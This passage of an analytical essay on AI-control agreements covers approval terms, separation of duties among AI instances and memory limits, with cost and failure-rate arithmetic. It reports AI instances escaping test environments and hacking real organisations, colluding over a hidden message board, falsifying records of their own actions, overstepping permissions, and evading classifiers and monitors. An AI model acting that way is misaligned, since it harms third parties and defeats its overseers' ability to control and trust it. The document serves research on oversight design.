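| A plan | Renegotiating this year's paper contracts | Steps that the plan left vague |
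| Only actions that nobody can undo | Deleting a database and its backups | Harmful actions that look reversible |

### How approval slows a violation

An AI that needs no approval can act as fast as its software runs. Under an approval term it waits for a person at each step:

added delay = approvals that must follow one another × time per approval.

Suppose a route to breakout takes 500 external actions of two seconds each, each depending on the result of the last. Without approvals, the AI would finish in 17 minutes. If each approval takes ten minutes, including the wait for a free reviewer, the route takes about three and a half days if reviewers work around the clock, or more than ten working days if they work eight hours a day. But if the actions can be split among 100 instances working in parallel, each doing five one after another, the approvals add only 50 minutes. If a person approves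 the whole plan at once, the approval adds only ten minutes.

Waiting for approval gains little time by itself. A refusal gains much more, because the AI must then find another way or give up. Each request also leaves a record of what action the AI requested, when, and who approved it. This record shortens the response time, because investigators can use it to trace a violation and reverse its steps, and a run of odd requests may be the first sign of a violation.

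### How many reviewers it takes

The number of people needed grows with the number of instances:

reviewers at work = instances × requests per hour × minutes per request ÷ 60.

If 1,000 instances each make ten requests an hour and each request takes one minute to review, about 167 people must be reviewing at any moment. A full-time employee covers 40 of the 168 hours in a week, so the developer would need a staff of about 700, before holidays and sick leave. At the wage of $25 an hour assumed for the caps on capital, they would cost $100,000 a day. That is about fifteen times the cost of renting enough H100s to hold a trillion-parameter model and 1,000 instances, which would be about $6,600 a day at the prices and memory sizes assumed earlier.

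This ratio gets worse as hardware and algorithms improve. If the same budget later pays for 10,000 instances, the developer needs about 1,670 reviewers at work or has to loosen the term. The developer must also decide what happens to requests that nobody answers in time. If they are approved by default, a violator can flood the reviewers with harmless requests until a harmful one passes unread.

A looser grade saves a lot of labour. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions between people and AI agents, models that carry out tasks by operating other software. Only 0.8 percent of the agents' actions appeared irreversible, according to a summary by the software company Cosmic. The table applies that share to the 10,000 requests an hour. The batch sizes and reading times are invented.

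| What people review | Reviews per hour | Time per review | Reviewers at work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each action | 10,000 | 1 minute | 167 |
| Batches of 20 similar actions | 500 | 2 minutes | 17 |
| Plans covering 40 actions | 250 | 10 minutes | 42 |
| Irreversible actions only | 80 | 5 minutes | 7 |

When a reviewer approves actions in a batch, each one gets six seconds of attention, so the reviewer can miss a harmful action among nineteen routine ones. The reviewer reads a plan properly, but the AI may go further than the plan implied. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case inside the company. Someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and it tried to use a role with full administrative control before an automatic check stopped it.

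The tier for irreversible actions saves the most labour but depends most on judging correctly, in advance, which actions can be undone. For instance, a company can cancel a server rental, but by then a copy of the AI that ran there may have moved elsewhere. Software outside the AI's control has to classify the actions, because an AI that is violating the agreement will label dangerous ones as harmless.

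### How carefully people review

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, long asked users by default for approval before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic reports that users approve 97 percent of these requests. Its earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gave 93 percent. Most requests are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. If one request in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 percent.

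A better measure is how many dangerous requests people catch. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor swapped one request for a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. In the staffing example, reviewers who handle one request a minute would pass 50 requests within their first hour.

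These rates give a rough idea of how often a violator would get through. If a route needs several dangerous approvals and reviewers judge each one independently, the chance that they refuse none is:

| Dangerous requests on the route | At a 13.6% refusal rate | At a 5% refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86% | 95% |
| 5 | 48% | 77% |
| 10 | 23% | 60% |
| 20 | 5% | 36% |

Even inattentive reviewers would probably stop a route that needs 20 openly dangerous steps. A capable violator would improve its chances by using fewer steps or disguising them.

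The experiment may understate how well people would review commands under an agreement. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so a mistake had no consequences for them, and reviewing commands was a side task. Trained reviewers who expect sabotage might catch far more of it. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was arguing for a feature that replaces approval requests.

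People seem to look harder at plans. When Claude presents one for approval, users reject it 39 percent of the time. Some probably just want a different design, so the figure doesn't show that they would spot a dangerous plan. But it suggests that they read plans before answering, which is a reason for an agreement to have its reviewers spend their time on plans.

Users also hand over more control as they gain experience. Cosmic notes that the longest stretches Claude Code works without stopping have grown steadily to over 45 minutes, instead of jumping with each new model. This suggests that users' growing trust played a part, as well as better models. By June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without an approval request. About 5 percent of users allowed any command. Another 43 percent allowed everything in a language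 such as Python, which is far too wide a class of actions to approve and nearly the same as allowing any command, because a Python program can do almost anything on the machine. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks switched off.

Psychologists call the tendency to go along with a machine's suggestions automation bias. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act provides that people overseeing high-risk systems should be able to stay aware of it. Awareness may not be enough when there is too much to check. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) notes the finding from automation research that operators who can't keep up with a system come to rely on it too much.

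### Letting software do the approving

Anthropic responded to approval fatigue by having another model handle most approvals. In "auto mode", a classifier checks each risky action and blocks those that look destructive or go beyond what the user asked for. Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans in August 2026, and in October Anthropic announced that most Claude apps would follow.

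The classifier blocked 89 percent of the 1,053 dangerous commands in the test, however long the session had lasted. It did less well on subtler cases. Anthropic collected 52 real actions in which Claude had overstepped its instructions, and an early version of the classifier missed 17 percent of them. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. It might, for example, treat a request to tidy up a proposed change as permission to overwrite the project's history. A human reviewer who has approved a vague plan can likewise mistake that approval for consent to a specific action.

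People and software can share the work. The classifier's quick first stage flags 8.5 percent of harmless actions and misses 6.6 percent of the overstepping ones. A slower second stage rechecks the flagged actions, which cuts false alarms to 0.4 percent but raises misses to 17 percent. If people did the rechecking instead, they would review about 850 of the 10,000 requests an hour, which 14 reviewers could handle. Nearly all of those 850 would still be harmless, though, so the reviewers could tire as the testers did.

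The classifier's input excludes Claude's own explanations, because a persuasive one might lead to a bad decision. An agreement could also have human reviewers see only the action and its likely effects, without the AI's argument for it. This seems a sensible precaution given the experiments in which AI out-persuaded professional fundraisers, though it would make some legitimate requests harder to understand.

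These rates don't measure how well the classifier catches an AI that is trying to deceive it. Anthropic tuned it to catch overeager behaviour and honest mistakes, and wrote that it did not currently see models pursuing goals of their own in practice. In the closest test, Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into real coding sessions. The classifier missed 12 percent of them at first and 7 percent after Anthropic strengthened it. A violator that can try repeatedly would eventually succeed against a 7 percent miss rate, so the limit on attempts also matters. Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session.

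### What approval costs in useful work

Among business customers who adopted auto mode, its users complete about 25 percent more pull requests (proposed sets of code changes). If auto mode caused the whole difference, requiring manual approval would reduce a programmer's output by a fifth. The people who chose auto mode may have been more productive anyway, so the reduction could be smaller.

The cost rises as AI produces more work to review. He and colleagues studied a software company whose technology chief set a goal in June 2025 of doubling output with AI within a year. They followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. By April 2026 the average active developer was producing 2.09 times as many as in early 2025. The study's main estimate is that using AI raised each developer's output about one and a half times. The company's total volume grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, but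 it had only one and a half times as many reviewers, so the load on each of them doubled. Review became thinner:

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by AI | 19% | 84% |

Reviewers still commented on about 1.7 times as many pull requests as before, since 21 percent of the larger volume is more than 39 percent of the old one. If the company had kept the old share with that amount of reviewing, it could have handled only 1.7 times its original volume instead of 3.1 times, a reduction of nearly half.

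Under the lighter review, the share of changes that developers later reversed stayed roughly flat, and there was no sign of a sudden drop in quality. He and his colleagues caution that such measures miss many defects. The measures would also miss sabotage, because developers reverse only the changes they know to be faulty.

For some projects, approving each step would use up all the time that AI saves. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes how he had Claude translate Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, into the programming language Rust. Sumner created Bun and works at Anthropic, which bought it in 2025. One engineer finished translating the original 535,496 lines of code in 11 days in May 2026, with up to about 64 instances of Claude working at once. Sumner estimates that three engineers would have needed about a year to do it by hand, and says that they would never have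 done it.

The instances saved 6,502 sets of changes, 695 of them in the busiest hour. At one minute per set, approving them all would have taken 108 hours, and the busiest hour would have needed 12 reviewers. Most sets would take longer than a minute to read. The finished translation added about a million lines, which one person would need a year to read if they read 500 lines an hour.

A term that covers only external actions would have been much less burdensome here, because most of the work changed only the project's own files. The main approval would have come at the end, when Sumner merged the new version into the main project. He based that decision on a test suite with more than a million checks, AI reviews of each change, and his own reading of much of the code. The translation introduced 19 known faults, all since repaired. This process worked well against accidental errors, but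 one approval covered a million lines, and a deliberate flaw not covered by the tests could have been merged with the rest.

The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that Anthropic opposes rules requiring manual approval of every action, arguing that they add friction without necessarily improving safety. The evidence supports this for routine work inside a project but is weaker for actions that affect other people, which some users still want to decide on themselves. An engineer quoted in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* uses auto mode for all of his own code, but switches back to manual approval when Claude reviews a colleague's work on his behalf. An agreement could similarly require approval for actions that affect other people but not for routine work inside a project.

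### When the AI can get round the approver

An approval term slows an AI only if the AI can't act without approval. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three cases in which a Claude model had gained access to a real organisation's systems without authorisation. In each case, according to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the model had first reached the internet during a security test that involved another company's test environment.

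Paganini (2026) explains in *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations* that the tests were meant to run in isolated, fictional environments, but a misconfiguration left a way out. Three models were involved, and they behaved differently once there was evidence that the targets were real. According to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026), Anthropic found the cases by reviewing more than 141,000 test runs. It began the review after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped from a test and attacked the AI company Hugging Face.

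The safeguard in these tests was isolation, and once it failed, the models could continue without anyone's permission. A written approval rule would have made no difference unless something enforced it. An agreement therefore has to deny the AI direct access to passwords and network connections. A separate system can hold them and carry out each request only after a person has approved it. In the invented example from the first section, an approval rule added 100 days to the route that stays on the developer's machines. If the AI finds one unguarded connection on that route, the route again takes 20 days.

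In September 2026, OpenAI suspended all training, testing and internal use that gave its most capable models access to tools, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. Without tools, a model can still write answers, but it can't run code, browse the web or operate other systems. The suspension has the same effect as an approval term under which reviewers refuse every request.

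The suspension lasted 11 days. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training and internal use resumed on 1 October. OpenAI had already paused some internal use of its models after the attack on Hugging Face. It has given no figure for the cost of the 11-day suspension, but it says that meeting its new security standards has brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

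OpenAI ended the suspension by closing technical routes, including access to the internet, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). It had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and badly configured services that let them escape, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed these and said it had found no route to the internet that agents could easily use while hiding their activity from its monitors.

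In October, the outside reviewers METR and Redwood Research said that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several more weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system. One could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs. An agreement that relies on approval would need break-out tests of this kind before it takes effect and again for each new model, because a more capable model may find a way around the approver that earlier models missed.

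## Separation of duties among AI instances

When one AI approves another's request, the two may want the same thing. A separation term divides sensitive tasks so that no single instance may propose, approve and carry out the same task, and it lets instances communicate only through channels that humans can read. For a payment, for example, one instance proposes the transfer, another checks it against the contract, and a third, the only one with access to the bank account, sends the money. A person can fill any of these roles.

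When duties are separated among AI instances, a violator can't act alone. It has to find other instances that will join it, agree on a plan with them, and coordinate the steps without people noticing. This takes time, and any honest instance it approaches may report it.

### From two keys to two people

The computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder described the principle in 1975 and credited Roger Needham with pointing out in 1973 that it was relevant to computers. A two-key lock is safer than a one-key lock because different people or programs can hold the keys. Shostack's *Star Wars and Separation of Privilege* quotes their conclusion that "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust is sufficient" to compromise the protected information.

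In 1987, David Clark and David Wilson brought accountants' separation of duties into computer security. They argued that businesses worry less about secrets leaking than about someone falsifying the records. In a typical office, one clerk prepares a payment voucher, a supervisor approves it, and a different clerk issues the cheque, so a fraud takes three people. They also suggested picking the people for each task at random, so that conspirators can't count on working together.

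The US Air Force's *Air Force Instruction 91-104 (Two-Person Concept)* (2013) requires at least two authorised people at any nuclear weapons task where one person alone could do something forbidden. In missile silos, the two launch keys are too far apart for one person to turn both, as The President and the Bomb's *Two-man rule* explains. The Air Force screens both people for reliability beforehand, so safety doesn't depend on the two-person rule alone. It also requires each of them to know the task's safety requirements and be able to "promptly detect an incorrect act". An AI reviewer that lacks the context to recognise a wrong step wouldn't meet this standard, however independent it was.

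### How much a common cause takes away

Suppose each instance has a 5 percent chance of being willing to join a violation, and a sensitive task needs three instances. If their choices are independent, all three are willing in 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 of cases, or one in 8,000. But suppose 80 percent of the risk comes from something they share, such as a flaw in their training. Then in 4 percent of cases all three defect together, and the figure is about one in 25. In general,

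chance that all defect ≈ shared risk + (separate risk)ⁿ,

where n is the number of instances and the two risks add up to 5 percent.

| Share of the risk with a common cause | Three instances | Ten instances |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 8,000 | 1 in 10 trillion |
| 1% | 1 in 1,600 | 1 in 2,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 200 | 1 in 200 |
| 50% | 1 in 40 | 1 in 40 |
| 80% | 1 in 25 | 1 in 25 |

Once a tenth of the risk comes from a cause the instances share, adding seven more instances provides almost no extra protection. An agreement provides more protection by reducing what the instances have in common.

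When a developer runs 100 sensitive tasks a day and assigns the instances at random, a trio in which all three instances are willing comes up on average every 80 days if the instances are independent, but every six hours if 80 percent of the risk is shared. With independent instances, trios that mix willing and honest instances come up about 1,140 times as often as fully willing ones, and in each mixed trio an honest instance could raise the alarm. With the shared risk, mixed trios are less common than fully willing ones. A cautious violator would sound out its partners before revealing anything, so the real number of warnings would be lower in both cases.

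### Do copies count as separate parties?

Whether copies of one model count as separate depends on why one of them would defect. If one instance reads a web page with hidden instructions to send money to a stranger, another instance that never saw the page has no reason to send it. The same is true if one instance misreads a file or makes an unlucky choice of words, since models pick their words partly by chance. Copies work well as a check on such accidents.

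If the model is misaligned, every copy has the same goals. The copies might not even need to discuss a plan, because each could work out what it would do in the others' place. An agreement meant to guard against a misaligned model should therefore count all copies of that model as one party. Developers can still use copies to check each other for mistakes, but they shouldn't multiply the copies' failure probabilities as if the failures were independent.

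### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 hundreds of AI instances that were supposed to be isolated from one another broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing its models' hacking skills on a set of exercises called ExploitGym, with some safeguards switched off. The models got out of the test environment and compromised parts of both companies' systems, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

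METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of instances OpenAI launched found an unsanctioned message board and posted more than 70,000 messages and files on it. About 700 took part in the attack.

Each instance was meant to be separate, in its own closed environment, but they all downloaded software from the same internal service, where they could leave traces that others could see. OpenAI found that instances had been leaving each other notes on this service since May. An alert on 27 June led staff to the activity, but the staff on call advised that the test did not need to be stopped. After an outage on 4 July, OpenAI switched to a fresh copy of the service, which erased the old messages, and restarted its tests on 7 July.

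The instances were writing to each other again within about 20 hours of the board being erased. The attack began about two and a half days later, on 11 July. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July, and OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, eleven days after the instances had resumed writing to each other. The instances were nowhere near an irreversible advantage, but erasing the board had delayed them for much less time than OpenAI took to notice the activity.

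The instances also agreed quickly. METR looked at 533 instances that were active on the board in this period and found that over 90 percent joined the attack. Participation had been around 20 percent until one instance confirmed a way to read files on Hugging Face's servers. An instance's decision thus depended heavily on what others had posted, so the board was a common cause of the instances' decisions. The tasks were another common cause. OpenAI reports that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 exercises, and 93 percent of the exercises discussed on the board came from those 198. Instances stuck on different impossible problems could all benefit from the same way of fooling the program that marked their work.

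The instances also organised themselves. One instance sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Others agreed to experiments that would probably ruin their own results but help the rest, so people drafting an agreement can't assume that instances will compete with one another. The instances set up their own separation of duties, with holds and vetoes, but it worked only some of the time. In one case an instance gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a risky step, then went ahead when nobody replied.

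At least one instance judged the attack malicious and stayed out, but this had no visible effect on the others. Staying out neither blocks the task nor alerts a person, and a separation term works only if an honest instance can do at least one of these.

### Reading what the instances write

A channel that people can read is useful only if someone reads it. About 63,000 of the items on the board were messages rather than files. At one minute each, reading them would take 1,050 hours, or 26 working weeks, to cover less than a week of activity. Many were strings of abbreviations in capital letters. Other instances often understood them at once, and METR thinks this may be because the instances were copies of the same or similar models working on similar tasks.

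METR had to leave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, which gives some idea of how well a model reviews instances like itself. It often adopted the point of view of the instance it was reviewing. In one case, an instance had used stolen credentials to propose a harmful code change under an innocent description, and the reviewing model didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. METR had a second reviewing model recheck the case, and that model suggested the first might have overstated the problem, partly because the other instances on the board had approved the change. METR saw no sign that the reviewing models lied, and better prompts helped somewhat.

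An agreement could make the channel easier to read by allowing only short messages in a fixed form, such as "approve" or "refuse" with one sentence of reasons, and no more of them than the readers can handle. Each instance would also need its own login and no write access to any shared service. Inspectors could test this by leaving a harmless note in one instance's workspace and checking whether any other instance finds it. They would have to test many places, since the instances in July used other message boards and outside services.

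### What the attack leaves open about motive

The attack shows that the instances could work together, but not that they wanted to escape or gain power. Fortune (2026) quotes OpenAI's early explanation that the models acted "in pursuit of solving the evaluation problem". OpenAI's technical report also describes them as cheats looking for the answers. METR thinks they mainly wanted to find out how the marking program worked. It used models to review 100 instances that joined in the busiest hour. These models classified the main motive as understanding or accessing the marking program for about 60 instances, and as finding solutions or other instances' records for about 30. METR didn't have time to check these classifications in detail.

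The instances were not harmless under either account. Many recognised that the attack went beyond their task and joined anyway. They also tried to falsify the records of their own actions, although in the reasoning METR saw, they aimed to deceive the marking program and not people. Instances with a worse goal could have used the same board just as quickly.

### Would different models do better?

Using models from different developers should reduce the shared risk, though perhaps by less than hoped. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested a similar idea with ordinary software. They had 27 students at two universities independently write a program, from the same specification, to decide whether to launch a missile interceptor, and ran every version on a million test cases. Six versions never failed, and the worst failed in under 1 percent of cases. But two or more failed together in 1,255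 cases, about ten times as many as independent failures would have produced, because the students had found the same parts of the problem hard.

Language models have more in common than those students, because their developers train them on much of the same text. Elliot Kim, Avi Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected from random guessing among three wrong options. Larger and more accurate models had more closely correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), by Shashwat Goel and colleagues, also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable, and that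 models acting as judges favour models similar to themselves.

So the protection from mixing models may weaken as the models improve. But these studies measured unintentional mistakes on test questions. Two models can misread the same chemistry question without sharing a hidden goal, and nobody has measured how often different models would take part in the same violation.

Eric Drexler, a researcher known for his early work on nanotechnology, argues in *Applying superintelligence without collusion* (2022) that people too readily assume that highly capable AI systems will act as a bloc. Collusion gets harder as the number of participants grows, since any one of them may be able to end it by exposing it, and as they differ more in knowledge, abilities and roles. A developer can create these conditions by giving each system a narrow task, keeping it from learning what the others are doing, and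 having some systems look for faults in the others' work.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, rejects separation of duties for very capable systems. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he argues that sufficiently intelligent agents could coordinate by reasoning about each other's code, even when people try to play them off against one another. If he is right, separation stops working at about the level of ability where people would need it most. His objection is weaker for systems that can't predict each other this well, particularly if they can't see each other's code or exchange messages.

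The Hugging Face attack shows that instances with different tasks can collude quickly at today's level of ability, but it doesn't settle the dispute because none of Drexler's conditions held. About 95 percent of the instances ran on one research model and about 5 percent on GPT-5.6 Sol, both from the same developer. They had the same kind of task, a common obstacle and a way to talk, and nobody had assigned any of them to catch the others.

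### What separation costs in useful work

Every party to a sensitive task has to understand it. If each check required reading 20,000 tokens of background (an invented figure), then checking each of the 10,000 requests an hour in the earlier staffing example twice would take 400 million tokens an hour. Checking only the 80 irreversible actions among them would take 3.2 million. Each handover also adds a delay, and the next instance won't see anything the proposing instance leaves out of its summary.

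Whether dividing work among agents helps or harms the result depends on the task. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), by Yubin Kim and colleagues, compared single agents with several kinds of teams. On financial analysis, where agents can work on separate parts at once, a team with a central coordinator did about 81 percent better than a single agent. On tasks where each step depends on the one before, every kind of team did 39 to 70 percent worse. Agents that worked in parallel without checking each other multiplied errors about 17 times, compared with about four times for teams with a coordinator. This is some evidence that a separate checker is useful even apart from security.

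*How we built our multi-agent research system* (Anthropic, 2025) reports a similar gain on research questions. A lead model with several assistants did 90 percent better than a single agent on Anthropic's internal test. Such teams used about fifteen times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, while single agents used about four times as many, so the teams used nearly four times as much computing as a single agent. The teams in both studies could divide the work in whatever way suited it, whereas a separation term divides it at the dangerous steps. Such a term would therefore probably improve performance less and add more delay.

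Stopping instances from sharing what they learn causes a larger loss. METR believes the group in July reached several goals that even a long-running single instance of similar ability probably couldn't have reached, though it is unsure how much of the coordination helped. Instances that translate software or search for a drug could benefit from a shared board in the same way. OpenAI trains its models to work together through an official tool, and it believes this training led them to improvise their own channels when the tool was switched off. In one training run, the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication rose sharply as training went on. A developer might therefore have to give up some of its models' skill at teamwork to keep them apart.

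Most work doesn't require limits on what instances share. The 64 instances that translated Bun could have shared everything while they worked on their own copy of the code, as long as a separate party decided whether to merge it. The burden then falls on a few decisions instead of every conversation.

Running different models for those decisions costs more than running copies of one model. Copies of a trillion-parameter model can share one set of weights loaded on 13 H100s, which costs $624 a day at the rental price assumed earlier. Three models of that size from three developers need 39 H100s, or about $1,900 a day. The developer also has to give its rivals' models access to confidential work, and custodians have two more sets of weights to guard. If one of the three models is much weaker than the others, it may miss a well-disguised violation even if it is independent. The developer then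 has to choose between a checker that is likely to understand the task and one that is less likely to share the proposer's flaws.

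## Limits on persistent memory

A system can leave messages for its own later sessions even when its instances are kept apart. A language model starts each session with its weights and whatever text the surrounding software gives it. A plan that takes weeks therefore depends on persistent memory, the information an AI carries from one session to the next. An agreement can limit what persists.

| Where information can persist | Example | How long it lasts |
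|---|---|---|
| The context of a session | The conversation so far, including the model's reasoning | Until the session ends |
| Saved notes | A file listing what the AI has done and what comes next | Until someone deletes it |
| Databases | Customer records that the AI searches and updates | Often for years, because the business needs them |
| The weights | Facts and habits from further training | Until the developer restores an earlier version |
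| Traces in the outside world | A web page, or a comment in another company's code | Until the owner of that system removes them |

A ban on self-modification covers changes to the weights, and human approval covers most outside traces, although the agents of July 2026 managed to leave each other notes on a service inside OpenAI. The memory term therefore has to cover sessions, notes and databases. Databases are the hardest to limit, because an AI could write part of a plan into the comments field of a customer record, and a company can't erase its customer records every night.

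### Four possible limits

The strictest limit is to erase everything after each task. How much this restricts memory depends on when a task ends, because software can now keep a session going almost indefinitely. When a conversation grows too long, the software replaces it with a summary and continues, a process developers call compaction. Sessions can also hold a lot of text before compaction. Willison notes that GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3 percent on OpenAI's test of finding specific items in texts of 512,000 to a million tokens. An agreement that requires erasure therefore also has to cap session length and count summaries as memory.

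A size limit on notes hinders honest work before it hinders a violation. An AI helping an engineer may need pages of notes on design decisions and failed attempts. A violator might need only one line to record that it has copied 40 percent of the weights and where to resume. It doesn't need to write down its goal, since every session of a misaligned model starts with the same goals.

An expiry date on stored notes, such as deletion after 30 days, stops only plans that take longer than the time limit, and an AI can evade it by copying an old note into a new file on day 29. To prevent this, the software would have to track the age of the information instead of the file, which is difficult once the AI has reworded it.

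The fourth limit allows the AI to store information only in a form humans can read. The AI can keep long notes, but it would have to keep any hidden plan in text that an inspector may open at any time.

### How handovers slow a plan

Suppose a project takes 200 hours of work and the AI must stop after every 8 hours. It needs 25 sessions, with 24 handovers between them. If the plan survives each handover with probability 0.95, and the losses are independent, it survives all of them with probability

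0.95²⁴ ≈ 0.29.

So about 71 percent of such plans lose something on the way. The delay depends on how much a loss sets the AI back. If it has to repeat only the last session, the project takes 210 hours on average instead of 200. If it has to start again from the beginning, the average number of sessions is

(1 − pⁿ) ÷ ((1 − p) × pⁿ⁻¹),

where n is the number of sessions and p the chance of surviving one handover. For the 200-hour project this gives:

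| Chance of surviving one handover | Chance of surviving all 24 | Average work if each loss means starting again |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 79% | 226 hours |
| 0.95 | 29% | 396 hours |
| 0.90 | 8% | 931 hours |
| 0.80 | 0.5% | about 8,400 hours |

A violator with spare hardware can avoid most of this delay by starting the same plan several times at once, although each attempt leaves another trail for people to find. With ten independent attempts at 0.95, the chance that at least one gets through without a loss is 97 percent.

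A memory limit that makes a 200-hour violation take 396 hours does the same to an honest 200-hour project, such as a drug study, so a longer delay also means a greater loss of usefulness. Readable storage can ease this tradeoff somewhat. People can check the honest project's notes, fill in what is missing and brief the next session, which might raise the chance that each handover succeeds to 0.99. A violator gets no such help and has to disguise its notes, which might lower its chance to 0.90. The honest project would then take 226 hours on average and the violation 931. These probabilities are guesses, but no limit that treats all notes alike can produce such a gap.

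### As models do more in one session

Handovers matter less when an AI gets more done in each session. The best-known measure comes from METR, which times skilled people on software tasks and then gives the same tasks to AI agents. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that METR expects it to have a 50 percent chance of completing. METR (2026) put the horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, at 60 minutes. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives about 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, at 16 hours or more.

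If one session can do as much work as the horizon, the 200-hour project looks like this at 0.95 per handover:

| Model | Work per session | Handovers | Chance that the plan survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 199 | 1 in 27,000 |
| GPT-5 | 3 hours | 66 | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 16 | 44% |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early) | at least 16 hours | at most 12 | at least 54% |

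METR's earlier measurements showed the horizon doubling about every four months. If a 16-hour horizon kept doubling at that rate for a year, the project would need only one handover, and a memory limit would hardly slow it.

Treating the horizon as the capacity of a session is a simplification. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures task difficulty, not how long an AI can work alone. The model also fails half its tasks at the 50 percent horizon, whatever happens at the handovers. Agents usually finish several times faster than people, so the calendar delay is shorter than the table of working hours suggests. At four times human speed, the 196 extra hours in the 0.95 example would take about two days.

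The values are uncertain. METR calls any value above 16 hours unreliable with that set of tasks, because the best models solve too many of them. Even for Claude Opus 4.6, Lee reports a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours, which would put the plan's chance of survival between 14 and 86 percent. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 26 AIs on 228 tasks. He found that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

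*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., November 2026) updated METR's measurements. The new set includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but the models did worse on tasks that require judgment. When METR asked the models to design new tests for AI systems, its staff found none of the results useful. A breakout would probably require a lot of judgment, so time horizons measured on software tasks may overstate how much of a breakout a model could complete in one session.

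Figures from real work are also lower. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), agents' estimated success rate on the company's own research tasks rose between March and October from 23 to 46 percent for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent for tasks of four to eight hours. That would put the 50 percent horizon nearer 3 hours than 16. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* calculates that agents reach 80 percent success only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure upwards for vague or unsolvable assignments. By comparison, Mythos Preview's 80 percent horizon on METR's tasks was 4 hours.

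These figures suggest that a violator working in an unfamiliar environment would often have to correct its course, which would require remembering what had gone wrong. They don't show that memory limits would work better than METR's horizons suggest, because agents fail at real work for many reasons besides session length. OpenAI's success rates roughly doubled or more in seven months, so negotiators would have to recalculate the delay from a memory term at least as often as the delay from a compute cap.

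### What models lose when they forget

Some evidence that limiting memory makes a model less useful comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions. The player has to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error, so remembering earlier attempts is a large part of the task. A model plays through a harness, which The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes as the software that determines a model's tools, its memory between requests and how its context is handled.

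ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares two harnesses. In the standard one, Astra decides which visible notes to carry forward. The other, the Provider Adapter, uses OpenAI's own context management, which preserves the model's reasoning between requests in a form outsiders can't read and compacts long conversations. Astra's best scores were 62.7 percent with the standard harness and 99.9 percent with the adapter, but it got them at different settings for how much it reasons. The full results allow a fairer comparison:

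| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | about $38,000 | about $21,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | about $48,000 | about $19,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | about $41,000 | about $19,000 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | about $26,000 | about $17,000 |

On the games that Astra solved both ways, the adapter runs were also 3.66 times as fast and used about half as many tokens.

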